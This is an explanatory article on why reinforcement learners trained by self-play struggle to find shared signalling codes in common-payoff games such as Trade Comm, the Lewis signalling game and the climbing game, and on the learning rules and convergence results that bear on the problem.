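# Why Simple Common-Payoff Communication Games Are Hard for Self-Play Learners

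## What common-payoff communication games are and how agents learn them

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward, so no player can gain at another's expense. It is a communication game when the players hold different private information and have some way to signal it to each other. Philosophers use these games to study how words could acquire meaning if people had no earlier language in which to agree on them. In machine learning, the players are programs that start with no shared signalling code and have to learn one by trial and error. They often do badly at this, even when the rules are simple and the best possible score is obvious.

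Trade Comm is a game of this kind. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart et al., 2021) describes a version in which two players each independently receive one of n equally likely items. Player 1 makes one of n utterances, which player 2 observes. Player 2 then makes one of n utterances, which player 1 observes. Finally, each player privately requests one of the n × n possible trades, naming an item to give and an item to get. Both players score 1 if each asks to swap its own item for the other's. Otherwise both score 0.

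Sokota and colleagues set n to 12, which gives each player 12 utterances for 12 items, just enough to announce exactly which item it holds. If the players share a code that gives each item its own utterance, both know both items by the time they make their requests, and they score 1 in every game.

Without a code, each player knows its own item but has to guess the other's. Each guess is right one time in 12, and the trade needs both to be right, so the pair succeeds with probability 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. Players who do not coordinate cannot do better than this. If they ignore even their own items and pick at random among the 144 possible requests, each makes the right request one time in 144, and both do so in only one game out of 144², or 20,736.

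The 1/144 figure assumes that the two guesses are independent. If both players guess that they hold the same item, they win whenever they do, which is one game in 12, without using each other's messages. But guessing this way is already an agreement, which players who start without any agreements do not have.

A code can also be incomplete. Game theorists call it partial pooling when a code conveys some information but lets different states share a signal. Suppose player 1's utterances sort the 12 items into k groups, player 2's sort them into m groups, and each player bets on one fixed item from the group the other indicates. The pair then scores km/144. With six groups on each side, they score only 1/4. If the code works perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other (k = 12, m = 1), they score 1/12.

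Two people would finish this game in seconds by naming their items. A learning program has no names to use, only a list of 12 items and a list of 12 utterances, and nothing connects the third item to the third utterance. Sokota and colleagues call the game "deceivingly easy-sounding", and in their tests five established learning methods never found a perfect code.

This failure is odd because the game has so few obstacles. The players want the same outcome, so neither has a reason to lie. Utterances don't reduce the payoff, and every one arrives intact. There are also many good codes. Each player can match items to utterances one-to-one in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, all equally good, though a rule picked at random is one-to-one only about once in 18,600 tries. But the players start without a shared code, and neither can create one alone.

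### Policies, equilibria and the Lewis signalling game

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or a probability for each action, for everything the player might have observed so far. In Trade Comm, player 1's policy specifies what to utter with each item in hand and which trade to request after each reply. A joint policy is the set of all the players' policies, and it is optimal if no other joint policy has a higher expected reward. A code is the sender's rule for turning private information into signals, together with the receiver's rule for acting on them.

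A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its reward by changing only its own policy. Write u(π₁, π₂) for the reward two players can expect when they follow policies π₁ and π₂. Then the pair (π₁\*, π₂\*) is an equilibrium when

u(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ u(π₁, π₂\*) for every π₁, and u(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ u(π₁\*, π₂) for every π₂.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an equilibrium as a joint policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. In a common-payoff game, every optimal joint policy meets this condition. Sokota (2020) stresses that very bad joint policies can meet it too, in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, the master's thesis on which the paper draws.

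The Lewis signalling game is a simple example of both cases. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it in 1969, and Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, made it the starting point for a theory of how signals evolve. Nature picks a state of the world. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players receive a payoff only if the receiver chooses it.

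In the smallest version there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and success pays 1. The sender has four deterministic rules. It can match signals to states (signal 1 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2), cross them, or send the same signal whatever happens, which it can do in two ways. The receiver has the corresponding four. The expected rewards are:

| Sender's rule | Receiver matches acts to signals | Receiver crosses them | Receiver always does act 1 | Receiver always does act 2 |
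|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches signals to states | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Crosses them | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always sends signal 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always sends signal 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two entries of 1 correspond to the perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. Swapping the two signals for both players at once turns one code into the other and leaves the reward unchanged. According to Skyrms, this symmetry makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional. Real signals often have some natural resemblance to what they stand for, which helps them acquire their meaning, but Lewis deliberately left that help out of his game.

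A sender who always sends signal 1 and a receiver who always does act 1 succeed half the time. If only the sender changes its rule, the reward stays at 1/2 because the receiver ignores the signal. If only the receiver starts paying attention, the reward also stays at 1/2 because the signal never changes. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which the signals carry no information and the receiver ignores them. All four combinations of a constant sender and a constant receiver are babbling equilibria, so only two of the six deterministic equilibria in the table have a reward above 1/2.

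Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, measures this difference in bits by comparing the probability of a state after a signal with its probability before. A signal in a perfect code raises the probability of one state from 1/2 to 1, so it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A babbling signal leaves the probability at 1/2 and carries 0 bits. When a sender who matches meets a receiver who crosses, every signal still carries 1 bit about the state, but the pair scores 0, which is worse than babbling. Skyrms uses this case to show that successful communication depends on more than the quantity of information.

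### How a program learns to play

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards. Nobody shows the agent a correct action. It acts, sees what reward follows, and adjusts.

Skyrms illustrates a very simple version with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act it stands for. If they succeed, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. If an urn starts with one ball for each of two options, one success raises the chance of repeating that choice from 1/2 to 2/3.

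Q-learning keeps estimates in place of balls. For each situation s and action a, the agent stores a number Q(s, a), its current estimate of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, α is the step size, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the Lewis game each player acts once and the round ends, so the rule reduces to Q ← Q + α(r − Q), which makes Q a running average of rewards, weighted toward recent ones.

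An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never learn the value of the others, so agents have to explore. The usual method, epsilon-greedy, is to take a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate the rest of the time. Designers commonly start ε high and lower it to a small value during training.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy's probabilities depend on adjustable numbers, typically the weights of a neural network. After a game, the method shifts those numbers to make the actions the agent took more likely, with larger shifts for larger rewards. These agents explore because their choices start out random. Exploration fades as the probabilities approach 0 and 1, whether or not the agent has found a good policy.

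All of this theory assumes that the environment doesn't change, but in a communication game the environment includes the other player, whose behaviour can change as it learns. An independent learner ignores this problem. It treats its partner as part of the environment and updates only its own behaviour, using its own observations and the shared reward. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game (2011)* points out that such players need not know that they are in a communication game.

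Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an independent Q-learner learns the value of its actions averaged over whatever its partner did during training. For a Lewis sender, the estimate for signal 1 in state 1 reflects how often the receiver has recently answered signal 1 with act 1. If the receiver is still choosing at random, both signals have estimates near 1/2, and the sender has no reason to prefer either. Because the receiver is also learning, the average keeps changing.

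In the most common form of centralised training, the learning algorithm can use all information during training, including both players' private information, as long as each finished policy uses only what its own player can see. For example, a training program for Trade Comm could use both players' items when judging an utterance. Amato also counts training as centralised when all the agents share one neural network, since agents learning separately could not do that. The distinction is blurry because, by Amato's account, methods described as decentralised usually assume that every agent runs the same algorithm and updates at the same time.

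Zhang and colleagues define self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself, the approach behind well-known programs for Go, chess and poker. In communication games, the term also covers two separate learners that train only with each other. Because self-play describes who an agent trains with, it can be combined with either independent learning or centralised training.

### Three tasks that share the same games

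Researchers set these games for three different purposes, and a bad score means something different in each.

One purpose is to compute a good joint policy, a problem that Sokota and colleagues call decentralised control. A single designer specifies all the agents and may coordinate their training in advance. In Sokota and colleagues' version, the designer also has an exact simulator of the game and may produce the joint policy by any means. The agents have to respect the limits on information only when they play. A person could write a good policy for Trade Comm by hand, starting with "utterance 1 means item 1" and continuing down the list. The test is whether a general-purpose algorithm can find such a policy without being told that the game is about communication.

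In work on emergent communication, agents must instead develop a code through their own interactions, without a list of meanings from the designer. In *From Grunts to Lexicons (2025)*, for example, two agents forage on a 5 × 5 grid, and each sees only the 3 × 3 patch around it. In one of the games, there are two items with random scores. Each agent can see only one of the scores, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item together. The agents therefore have a reason to exchange scores but no predefined code for doing so.

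Ad hoc coordination is a different problem, in which an agent must cooperate with a partner that somebody else supplies, whatever that partner does. A related test, cross-play, pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose two Trade Comm teams have each learned a perfect code, chosen at random from all the one-to-one codes, and then swap their second players. Each listener now understands any given utterance correctly one time in 12 on average. Because the trade succeeds only if both listeners are right, the expected score falls from 1 to 1/144, the same as for players who never learned to communicate, even though both training runs had found an optimal joint policy.

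One game can be used to study several tasks, so it is easy to lose track of which task a result concerns. *Available games*, the catalogue for the OpenSpiel library of games for learning research, lists Trade Comm as an emergent communication game, while Sokota and colleagues use it to test decentralised control. When independent learners fail in that test, the failure is evidence against independent learning as a way to compute a joint policy. A planner that searches over whole codes might still succeed. The same independent learner might also succeed if it had time to practise with a stranger who already used a fixed code, because its partner would no longer be changing and it would face an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

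## Why each agent can be doing its best while the pair does badly

In a common-payoff game, every optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Such a change produces another joint policy, and no joint policy has a higher expected reward than an optimal one.

An equilibrium need not be optimal, as the babbling equilibria of the Lewis game show. Sokota's thesis gives an example without signals, in which two hikers lose each other on a mountain. Each has to decide alone whether to go on to the summit or back to the car. They score 2 if both go to the summit, 1 if both go to the car, and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the car is an equilibrium, because if one hiker went to the summit instead, the score would drop from 1 to 0. In another equilibrium, each hiker goes to the car with probability 2/3, and their expected score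 is only 2/3. An equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. If the hikers scored minus ten billion for meeting at the car and minus ten billion and one for missing each other, both going to the car would still be an equilibrium.

The existence of a bad equilibrium doesn't explain why learners end up in it. A hiker whose partner chooses at random has an expected payoff of 1/2 from the car and 1 from the summit, so two hikers who start by choosing at random should both drift towards the summit. They can drift towards the car instead if their early average payoffs favour it.

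### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a game with this property, called the climbing game. Two players each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table. The game has no private information or signaling, so neither can be the source of the difficulty.

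| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |

The best outcome is 11, when both play a. But against a partner that picks at random, Player 1 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 from a and (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 from c. Player 2's averages, taken down the columns, are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so it also prefers c. Each player has accurately learned what its actions are worth with a partner that hasn't learned anything yet.

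This is relative overgeneralisation: a learner prefers an action that does acceptably well with many partner behaviours to one that does best with the right partner behaviour. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to research on co-evolution, in which separate populations of candidate solutions evolve together. It gives a milder example, in which the best joint action has a payoff of 3, the payoff is −6 if only one player plays its half, and every other outcome gives 0. The best action is worth trying only if the partner plays its half more than 2/5 of the time, and a random partner with three actions does so 1/3 of the time. The threshold is higher in the climbing game. If player 2 splits its remaining choices evenly between b and c, player 1 does better with a than with c only when player 2 plays a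 more than about 65% of the time.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, describe the same trap in terms of worst-case rewards. A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the lowest reward a player can cause by deviating alone from the equilibrium is below the lowest reward any player can cause by deviating alone from that joint policy. In the climbing game, a lone deviation can turn either the 11 or the 7 when both play b into −30. When both play c, the lowest reward a lone deviation can cause is 0, so this joint policy shadows both equilibria, although it isn't an equilibrium itself.

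Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners first converged on both playing c, which gave a payoff of 5. Player 2 then found that b gave 6 while player 1 played c, and switched. Player 1 switched to b as well, which raised the payoff to 7, and both stayed there. One player could make each of these improvements alone, but going from 7 to 11 requires both to move at once. If only one makes that move, the payoff is −30.

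Claus and Boutilier also proved that such learners reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, with probability approaching 1, provided that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, each player keeps sampling all its actions, and exploration fades over time. The fading exploration also makes each later switch slower, since a player needs many samples of an alternative before it looks better than the action the player usually takes.

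### The same trap with signals

Sokota and colleagues used the Tiny Hanabi Suite, a set of six very small communication games, as a benchmark, and ordinary independent Q-learning solved only three of them. In each game, a dealer gives each player one card from a separate pile. Player 1 acts first, and player 2 sees that action, but not player 1's card, before acting. The payoff depends on both cards and both actions, so player 1's action affects the payoff directly as well as serving as a signal to player 2.

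In game C, player 1 holds I or II and plays A or B. Player 2 holds i or ii and responds with a or b. All four deals are equally likely.

| Player 1's card and action | i, answers a | i, answers b | ii, answers a | ii, answers b | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, plays A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| I, plays B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| II, plays A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
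| II, plays B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 |

Player 1 has four deterministic rules. With the best reply to each, they are worth:

| Player 1's rule | A best reply by player 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | always a | 1.75 |
| A with I, B with II | a, except b when holding ii after B | 2.5 |
| B with I, A with II | always b | 2.25 |
| Always B | always b | 2.0 |

The rule worth 2.25 is part of an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always answers b. With card I, player 1 earns 3 from B and 0 from A. With card II, it earns (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 from A and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 from B. So player 1 has no reason to change, and player 2 is already giving a best reply. Player 2 can ignore the signal here, but in the code worth 2.5 it has to read the signal whenever it holds ii. Both players must change to reach the better code. The reward falls to 0.5 if only player 1 switches, and to 1.25 if only player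 2 does.

The early averages can lead there too. Against an untrained partner, player 1 with card I prefers B by 2.25 to 1.25, although B is the wrong choice for the best code. With card II, it is indifferent. Suppose it settles on B with card I and still plays at random with card II. Player 2's best response to B is then b with either card. Its best response to A is b with card ii, and it is indifferent with card i. Player 1 with card II then earns 1.5 from A and 1 from B, so it settles on A, and the pair ends up at 2.25.

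The result can change if the players learn in a different order. If player 2 adapts first, while player 1 is still playing at random, player 2 learns to answer A with a, and to answer B with b when it holds ii. When it holds i after B, both answers are worth 1.5, and how it breaks this tie can decide which code the pair ends up with. If it settles on a, player 1 will prefer A with card I (2.5 to 1.5) and B with card II (2.5 to 1), which is the best code. If it settles on b, player 1 stays with B on card I (3 to 2.5).

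Game E adds a safe action, B. Player 1 can play A, B or C, and player 2 can answer a, b or c. Whatever the cards, B scores 8 if player 2 answers b and 4 otherwise. A and C score 10 if player 2 gives the one right answer for the cards, and 0 otherwise. C has no right answer when the cards are II and i. If player 1 plays C with card I and A with card II, player 2 can always work out the right answer, and the pair scores 10 every time.

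Against a random partner, B averages (4 + 8 + 4)/3 = 5.33. A averages 3.33 with either card, and C averages 3.33 with card I and 1.67 with card II. So player 1 starts with B, and player 2 soon learns to answer it with b, which raises B's value to 8. Suppose a signal yields 10 if player 2 answers it correctly, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise. It is now worth sending only if 10q > 8, or q > 80%. Before player 2 learned to answer B with b, the threshold was 53%. The signals therefore become harder to learn as player 2 gets better at answering B, the safe option.

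Player 2 would have to learn the signals from player 1's occasional exploration, but it can learn little from this. When player 1 sends A at random, it is equally likely to hold I or II, so a and c are each the right answer half the time. Player 2 may find a useful pair of answers by luck, but its rewards don't consistently favor keeping them. This is a joint exploration problem, because neither sending a new signal nor reading it increases the reward unless the other player is already doing its part, so both have to change together.

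### When both players learn at once

So far, one player has adapted while the other's behaviour stayed fixed. When both learn at once, each also adapts to behaviour that its partner is about to abandon. Sokota's thesis illustrates this moving-target problem with a game called evasion. Alice and Bob share a two-room house and want to avoid each other, so they score 1 for choosing different rooms and 0 for choosing the same one. Suppose both start in the left room. Each works out that the right room would score 1 if the other stayed put, so both move right. Then both move back left for the same reason, and the cycle repeats forever. Each makes the best possible reply to the other's last move, but they score 0 every time.

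Taking turns prevents the cycle. If only Alice updates while Bob's policy stays fixed, she moves to the other room and they are done. More generally, suppose each player in turn finds the best reply to the others' current policies and switches only if that raises the reward. Each switch then raises the reward, so the players never return to an earlier joint policy. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the switching must stop, and it stops where no player can improve the reward alone.

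Taking turns guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. In the climbing game, players who take turns reach 11 only if the player who holds still at the start is playing a. From the other two starting actions, they end at 7. Taking turns also requires a lot of data in large games, because after every switch the next player has to collect fresh data about its partner's new behaviour. Researchers who train neural networks therefore usually let everyone learn at once and accept the risk of cycling. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a partner as part of the environment is justified only while the partner's policy is frozen.

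The endless cycle in evasion is a worst case. It requires both players to keep switching fully to a best reply at the same moment, and learners that change gradually and explore at random tend not to stay synchronized. Claus and Boutilier tested Q-learners on a game that pays 10 if the two players' actions match and 0 if they don't, which is evasion with one player's rooms relabelled and a larger payoff. The learners coordinated within about 50 rounds, and in 100 trials they reached each of the two solutions about half the time. Gradual learning doesn't help in this way in the climbing game, because the wrong action has the higher average payoff.

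### Learning rules that discount bad rewards

If low rewards early in training mostly reflect a partner's poor play, a learner could give them less weight. Three families of learning rules do this. The ordinary Q-learning rule for a game in which each player acts once, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), instead uses the same learning rate α whether the reward r is above or below the current estimate Q.

Optimistic learning, also called distributed Q-learning, ignores bad surprises completely:

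Q ← max(Q, r)

The method sets each action's value to the best reward that action has ever produced. In the climbing game, player 1 ends up with 11 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c, and chooses a. To handle ties, each player keeps its current action unless another looks strictly better. Without this rule, the two players could choose actions from different optimal solutions. Matignon and colleagues report a proof that this method finds an optimal joint policy whenever the game has no randomness and every agent sees the full state.

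Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, takes bad surprises into account but reacts to them more slowly:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) if r ≥ Q
Q ← Q + β(r − Q) if r < Q, with β < α

A signal in game E that pays 10 a third of the time and 0 otherwise is worth 3.3 on average. If β is a tenth of α, player 1's estimate of that value settles around 8.3 instead, because that is where the rare large increases balance the frequent small decreases. With the same random partner, its estimate for the safe action B settles around 7.3. Signalling now ranks above B instead of below it, so player 1 will try it. But with card I, player 1 values A and C equally, so it may well choose A with both cards, and then player 2 learns nothing from the signal.

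A lenient learner starts out optimistic and becomes more realistic with experience. It always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate for an action. It ignores a lower reward with a probability that starts high and falls each time it takes that action. The idea is that a partner makes most of its mistakes early, so low rewards become more informative later. Matignon and colleagues consider the method hard to tune because the leniency schedule interacts with the exploration schedule.

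All three have trouble when rewards are random, because a low reward may then be due to chance rather than the partner's action. Suppose that in the climbing game, both agents choosing b gave a reward of either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average would still be 7, but an optimistic learner would remember the 14 and prefer b to a. Matignon and colleagues tuned several methods and tested them over 500 trials on three versions of the climbing game, which were the original, one with some random rewards, and one with all rewards random. The table shows how often the pair reached the best joint action.

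| Learning rule | No randomness | Some random payoffs | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not reported | not reported |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | not reported |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ sets each action's value between its average and maximum reward, closer to the maximum the more often that maximum occurs. It did best, but it works only in games where each player acts once, without observing anything first. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of the comparison. They say that it tends to overestimate actions when rewards are noisy, and that gradually reducing the leniency is meant to correct this.

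Communication games cause trouble here even if nothing after the deal is random, because a player can't see what its partner holds, so the same action with the same signal sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In the two-state Lewis game, an optimistic receiver that explores will eventually succeed with each act after each signal, and it will value all of them at 1. An optimistic sender will likewise value both signals at 1 in both states, so the players can't tell from their values which code is better. Under the tie rule, each player keeps whatever worked first. If the first success in state 1 and the first success in state 2 used the same signal, the sender keeps using it for both, and the pair is stuck at an average payoff of 1/2.

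More recent methods haven't removed this limitation. Zhu and colleagues' MaxMax Q-learning extends optimism to longer games. Each agent learns which situations could follow its action, samples some of them, and updates towards the one with the highest estimated value, as if its partners had chosen their best actions. The method often beat earlier ones on tasks prone to relative overgeneralisation, but Zhu and colleagues designed it for environments without randomness.

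*QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses nearly the opposite problem. A learner that always bases its estimates on the highest-looking value tends to pick values that are too high by chance. QSIM therefore averages over joint actions close to the best-looking one, giving more weight to those with similar effects. On one very hard battle map in the video game StarCraft II, it raised the median win rate of QMIX, a standard method, from 38.3% to 75.6%. But QSIM only changes how agents estimate the value of later situations. A single round of the climbing game has no later situations, so QSIM would not change the learning rule there.

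### More information during training

Another remedy is to provide more information during training. Many methods train an actor, which is the agent's policy, and a critic, which estimates how good the actor's choices are and is needed only during training. A centralised critic can use every agent's observations and actions. In the climbing game, it can learn that the reward is 11 when both agents choose a and that the −30 comes from a mismatch, so it would seem to solve the problem.

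In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that a critic that sees all agents' histories changes the actor in the same way, on average, as one that sees only its own agent's history. The actor must still choose without knowing what its partner will do, so its updates average over the partner's choices. When both players start at random, player 1's update weights its three actions by −19/9, −23/9 and 11/9, which are the averages from the climbing game's table divided by three and still favour c.

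In their experiment, with 50 runs per method, agents with either type of critic settled on both playing c, for a payoff of 5. That is lower than the 7 Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners reached, and this pair of actions isn't an equilibrium, since player 2 could get 6 by switching to b. A likely reason is that the agents had almost stopped exploring by the time b became the better reply.

The extra information can also make learning noisier. Lyu and colleagues proved that updates from a centralised critic vary at least as much as those from a decentralised one. In one of their examples, two agents each see a private random bit and must guess the other's. They score 10 if both guess right, −10 if both guess wrong and 0 otherwise. An agent can't do better than chance, and a decentralised critic correctly values every guess at 0. A centralised critic receives both bits, so it assigns a value of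 10, 0 or −10 depending on information the agent doesn't have.

Knowing the joint payoffs does help if the agents use them to choose what to explore. Claus and Boutilier tried this with learners that could see each other's actions. Each learner rated an action by the best payoff it could lead to, multiplied by the estimated probability that the partner would play the matching action. The test game had two solutions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty of 10 if the agents aimed for different 10-point solutions. Learners using this rule found a solution worth 10 every time, while learners using ordinary exploration sometimes settled on the one worth 2. Agents can't apply the rule directly in Trade Comm because they make their final requests in private.

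Lyu and colleagues also tested a single controller that chose both players' actions in the climbing game, and it always found the joint action with the payoff of 11. Planning methods that choose a whole code at once extend this approach to players with private information.

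## What is proved about learning a signalling code by trial and error

In the climbing game, learners avoid the best action because it has a low expected payoff while the partner is still choosing at random. In the two-state Lewis game, every signal and every act has an expected payoff of exactly 1/2 against a random partner, so any failure comes from the signalling itself. The game is also small enough that mathematicians have proved where some simple learners end up.

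### The payoff formula

Let x and y be the chances that the sender sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2. Let u and v be the chances that the receiver does act 1 after signals 1 and 2. In state 1, the pair succeeds with probability xu + (1 − x)v. In state 2 it needs act 2, so it succeeds with probability y(1 − u) + (1 − y)(1 − v). Each state comes up half the time, and averaging the two expressions gives

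expected reward = 1/2 + 1/2 (x − y)(u − v)

The difference x − y measures how far the sender's behaviour depends on the state, and u − v measures how far the receiver's behaviour depends on the signal. In a perfect code, both differences are 1 or both are −1. Both are 0 when the players babble, and the players do worse than chance when the differences have opposite signs.

Raising x changes the reward at the rate (u − v)/2, and raising y changes it at the rate −(u − v)/2. The receiver's rates are (x − y)/2 for u and −(x − y)/2 for v. Each player's rates are therefore zero whenever the other babbles, which is the joint exploration problem.

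Babbling is nevertheless easy to disturb. Suppose x − y is 0.02 and u − v is −0.01, so the players lean very slightly towards opposite codes. If both follow the rates above, the receiver adjusts faster than the sender, because the sender's difference is larger. Soon both differences are positive, and each then makes the other grow. The players return to babbling only if the two differences start as exact opposites. Babbling is therefore a saddle point, meaning that a few directions lead back to it and all the others eventually lead away. Leaving it takes time, though, because the push on each player is only as strong as the other's difference.

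Even a small fee for signalling can prevent this escape. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues (2006) studied a version in which the sender pays a fee to signal and the receiver pays a fee to listen, but either may choose not to. While the product (x − y)(u − v) is close to zero, the fee is nearly all that either player can learn about, so they may both stop signalling and listening before a code forms. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, agents that did not model each other succeeded less often as the fee rose. Lewis's game has no such fee, and most of the theorems below also assume there is none.

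### Urn learning with two states

The urn scheme from Skyrms's account, in which each success adds a ball for the choice that led to it, is also called Roth–Erev learning. In the two-state game, each of the four urns starts with one ball for each option.

Suppose the state in the first round is 2, the sender draws signal 1, and the receiver draws act 2 from the urn for signal 1. The round succeeds, so the sender adds a signal-1 ball to its state-2 urn and the receiver adds an act-2 ball to its signal-1 urn. This makes x 1/2, y 2/3, u 1/3 and v 1/2. The differences x − y and u − v are both −1/6, and the expected reward has risen from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/72. If the round had failed, the urns would not have changed.

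The two differences have the same sign because each success adds one ball to the sender's urns and one to the receiver's, for the same pairing of state and signal. If all the urns start equal, the sender's count for each pairing therefore always matches the receiver's. Let a and b be the counts that pair state 1 with signals 1 and 2, and let c and d be the corresponding counts for state 2. Then x − y and u − v both have the sign of ad − bc. Their product is never negative, so these players never do worse than babbling and never drift towards opposite codes.

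In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved that when the two states are equally likely, the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1. Each of the two perfect codes emerges with probability 1/2. Other starting mixtures of balls can make one code more likely, but the players still reach one of the two.

The proof tracks ad − bc, scaled by the number of balls. On average this quantity moves away from zero, and the random draws keep it from staying at zero, so the process can't settle at ordinary babbling. The hardest part was ruling out limits in which some state or signal accounts for almost none of the successes, because random draws have little effect there and the standard argument fails.

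### Imperfect codes with three or more states

With three states, a new kind of trap appears. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, work through this partial pooling code:

| State | Sender's signal | Receiver's act | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | signal 1 | act 1 or act 2, half the time each | 1/2 |
| 2 | signal 1 | act 1 or act 2, half the time each | 1/2 |
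| 3 | signal 2 or signal 3, half the time each | act 3 | 1 |

The average score is 2/3. States 1 and 2 share a signal, while state 3 has two. Giving signal 2 to state 2 would raise the score only if the sender and receiver changed together. If the sender alone switches to one signal per state, state 2 always fails and the score drops to 1/2. If the receiver alone starts answering signal 2 with act 2, state 3 fails half the time and the score also drops to 1/2.

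The players could escape without ever lowering their score. The sender could stop using signal 2 in state 3, since signal 3 works just as well. The receiver could then change its answer to signal 2 without affecting the score, because the signal is out of use. After that, the sender would gain by using signal 2 in state 2. Urn learners are unlikely to take this route, because every success with signal 2 in state 3 adds balls that reinforce the old behaviour.

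A rough calculation shows how unlikely the players are to abandon this code. After 6,000 rounds, the sender's urn for state 2 and the receiver's urn for signal 2 each contain about 1,000 balls. Suppose each urn still has only one ball for the better pairing. The players succeed with that pairing only if state 2 comes up and each draws that one ball, which has a probability of about one in three million per round. This probability keeps falling as the urns grow, and the expected number of such successes over all future rounds is only about 0.002.

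Argiento and colleagues had seen simulated players settle into codes like this, but learning was too slow to tell whether the players would eventually leave them. They listed the question as an open problem. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès answered it in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that urn learners' expected reward rises on average and converges, and that the learners' behaviour approaches the set of equilibria of the process's average motion.

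Hu and colleagues also identified imperfect codes that can last forever. In their test, a line joins a state and a signal if the sender keeps using that signal in that state. The lines divide the states and signals into connected groups. If every state and signal has at least one line, and every group contains either only one state or only one signal, learning has a positive probability of converging to that code. A state may therefore have several synonyms, or a signal may cover several states, but a signal that is one of several synonyms for a state cannot also cover another state. The three-state code above passes because one group is states 1 and 2 with signal 1, and the other is state 3 with signals 2 and 3. Complete babbling, which links every state to every signal, fails the test, and they showed that it is unstable. They state in their abstract that learners always end in a code that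 passes, but their numbered main theorems prove slightly less.

A positive probability could still be tiny. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, measured it by simulation. Barrett and Zollman give the results for 1,000 runs of a million rounds at each size:

| States and signals | Runs that failed | Score if one pair of states shares a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | 2/3 |
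| 4 | 21.9% | 3/4 |
| 8 | 59.4% | 7/8 |

The failed runs with three and four states ended near the scores in the last column. With eight states, 54.8% of all runs finished between 0.75 and 0.875, and another 4.6% finished lower. (Barrett and Zollman define failure as a score below 0.8, but the eight-state figure adds up only if it includes every run below 0.875.)

Urn learners fail more often as the game grows, but all of these runs still beat chance by a wide margin. A learner that scores no better than guessing has a different problem from the one seen in these simulations.

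### Learning rules that forget

Barrett and Zollman blame the urns' perfect memory, because an early habit that succeeds only some of the time keeps gaining balls and never loses any. When the two researchers added two balls after each success and removed one after each failure, the share of eight-state runs in the top scoring band rose from 40.6% to 88.8%.

They also tried a rule that replaces the running total with a running average, which makes it Q-learning for a single-step game. The players chose by softmax, so an option's probability rose exponentially with its estimated value, and a setting controlled how strongly differences in value affected the choice. In three-state games of 10,000 rounds, no run came close to a perfect code at the weakest setting, because the players chose too randomly. At the strongest setting, 96% to 100% of runs came close, and players who gave recent rewards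 the most weight succeeded most often.

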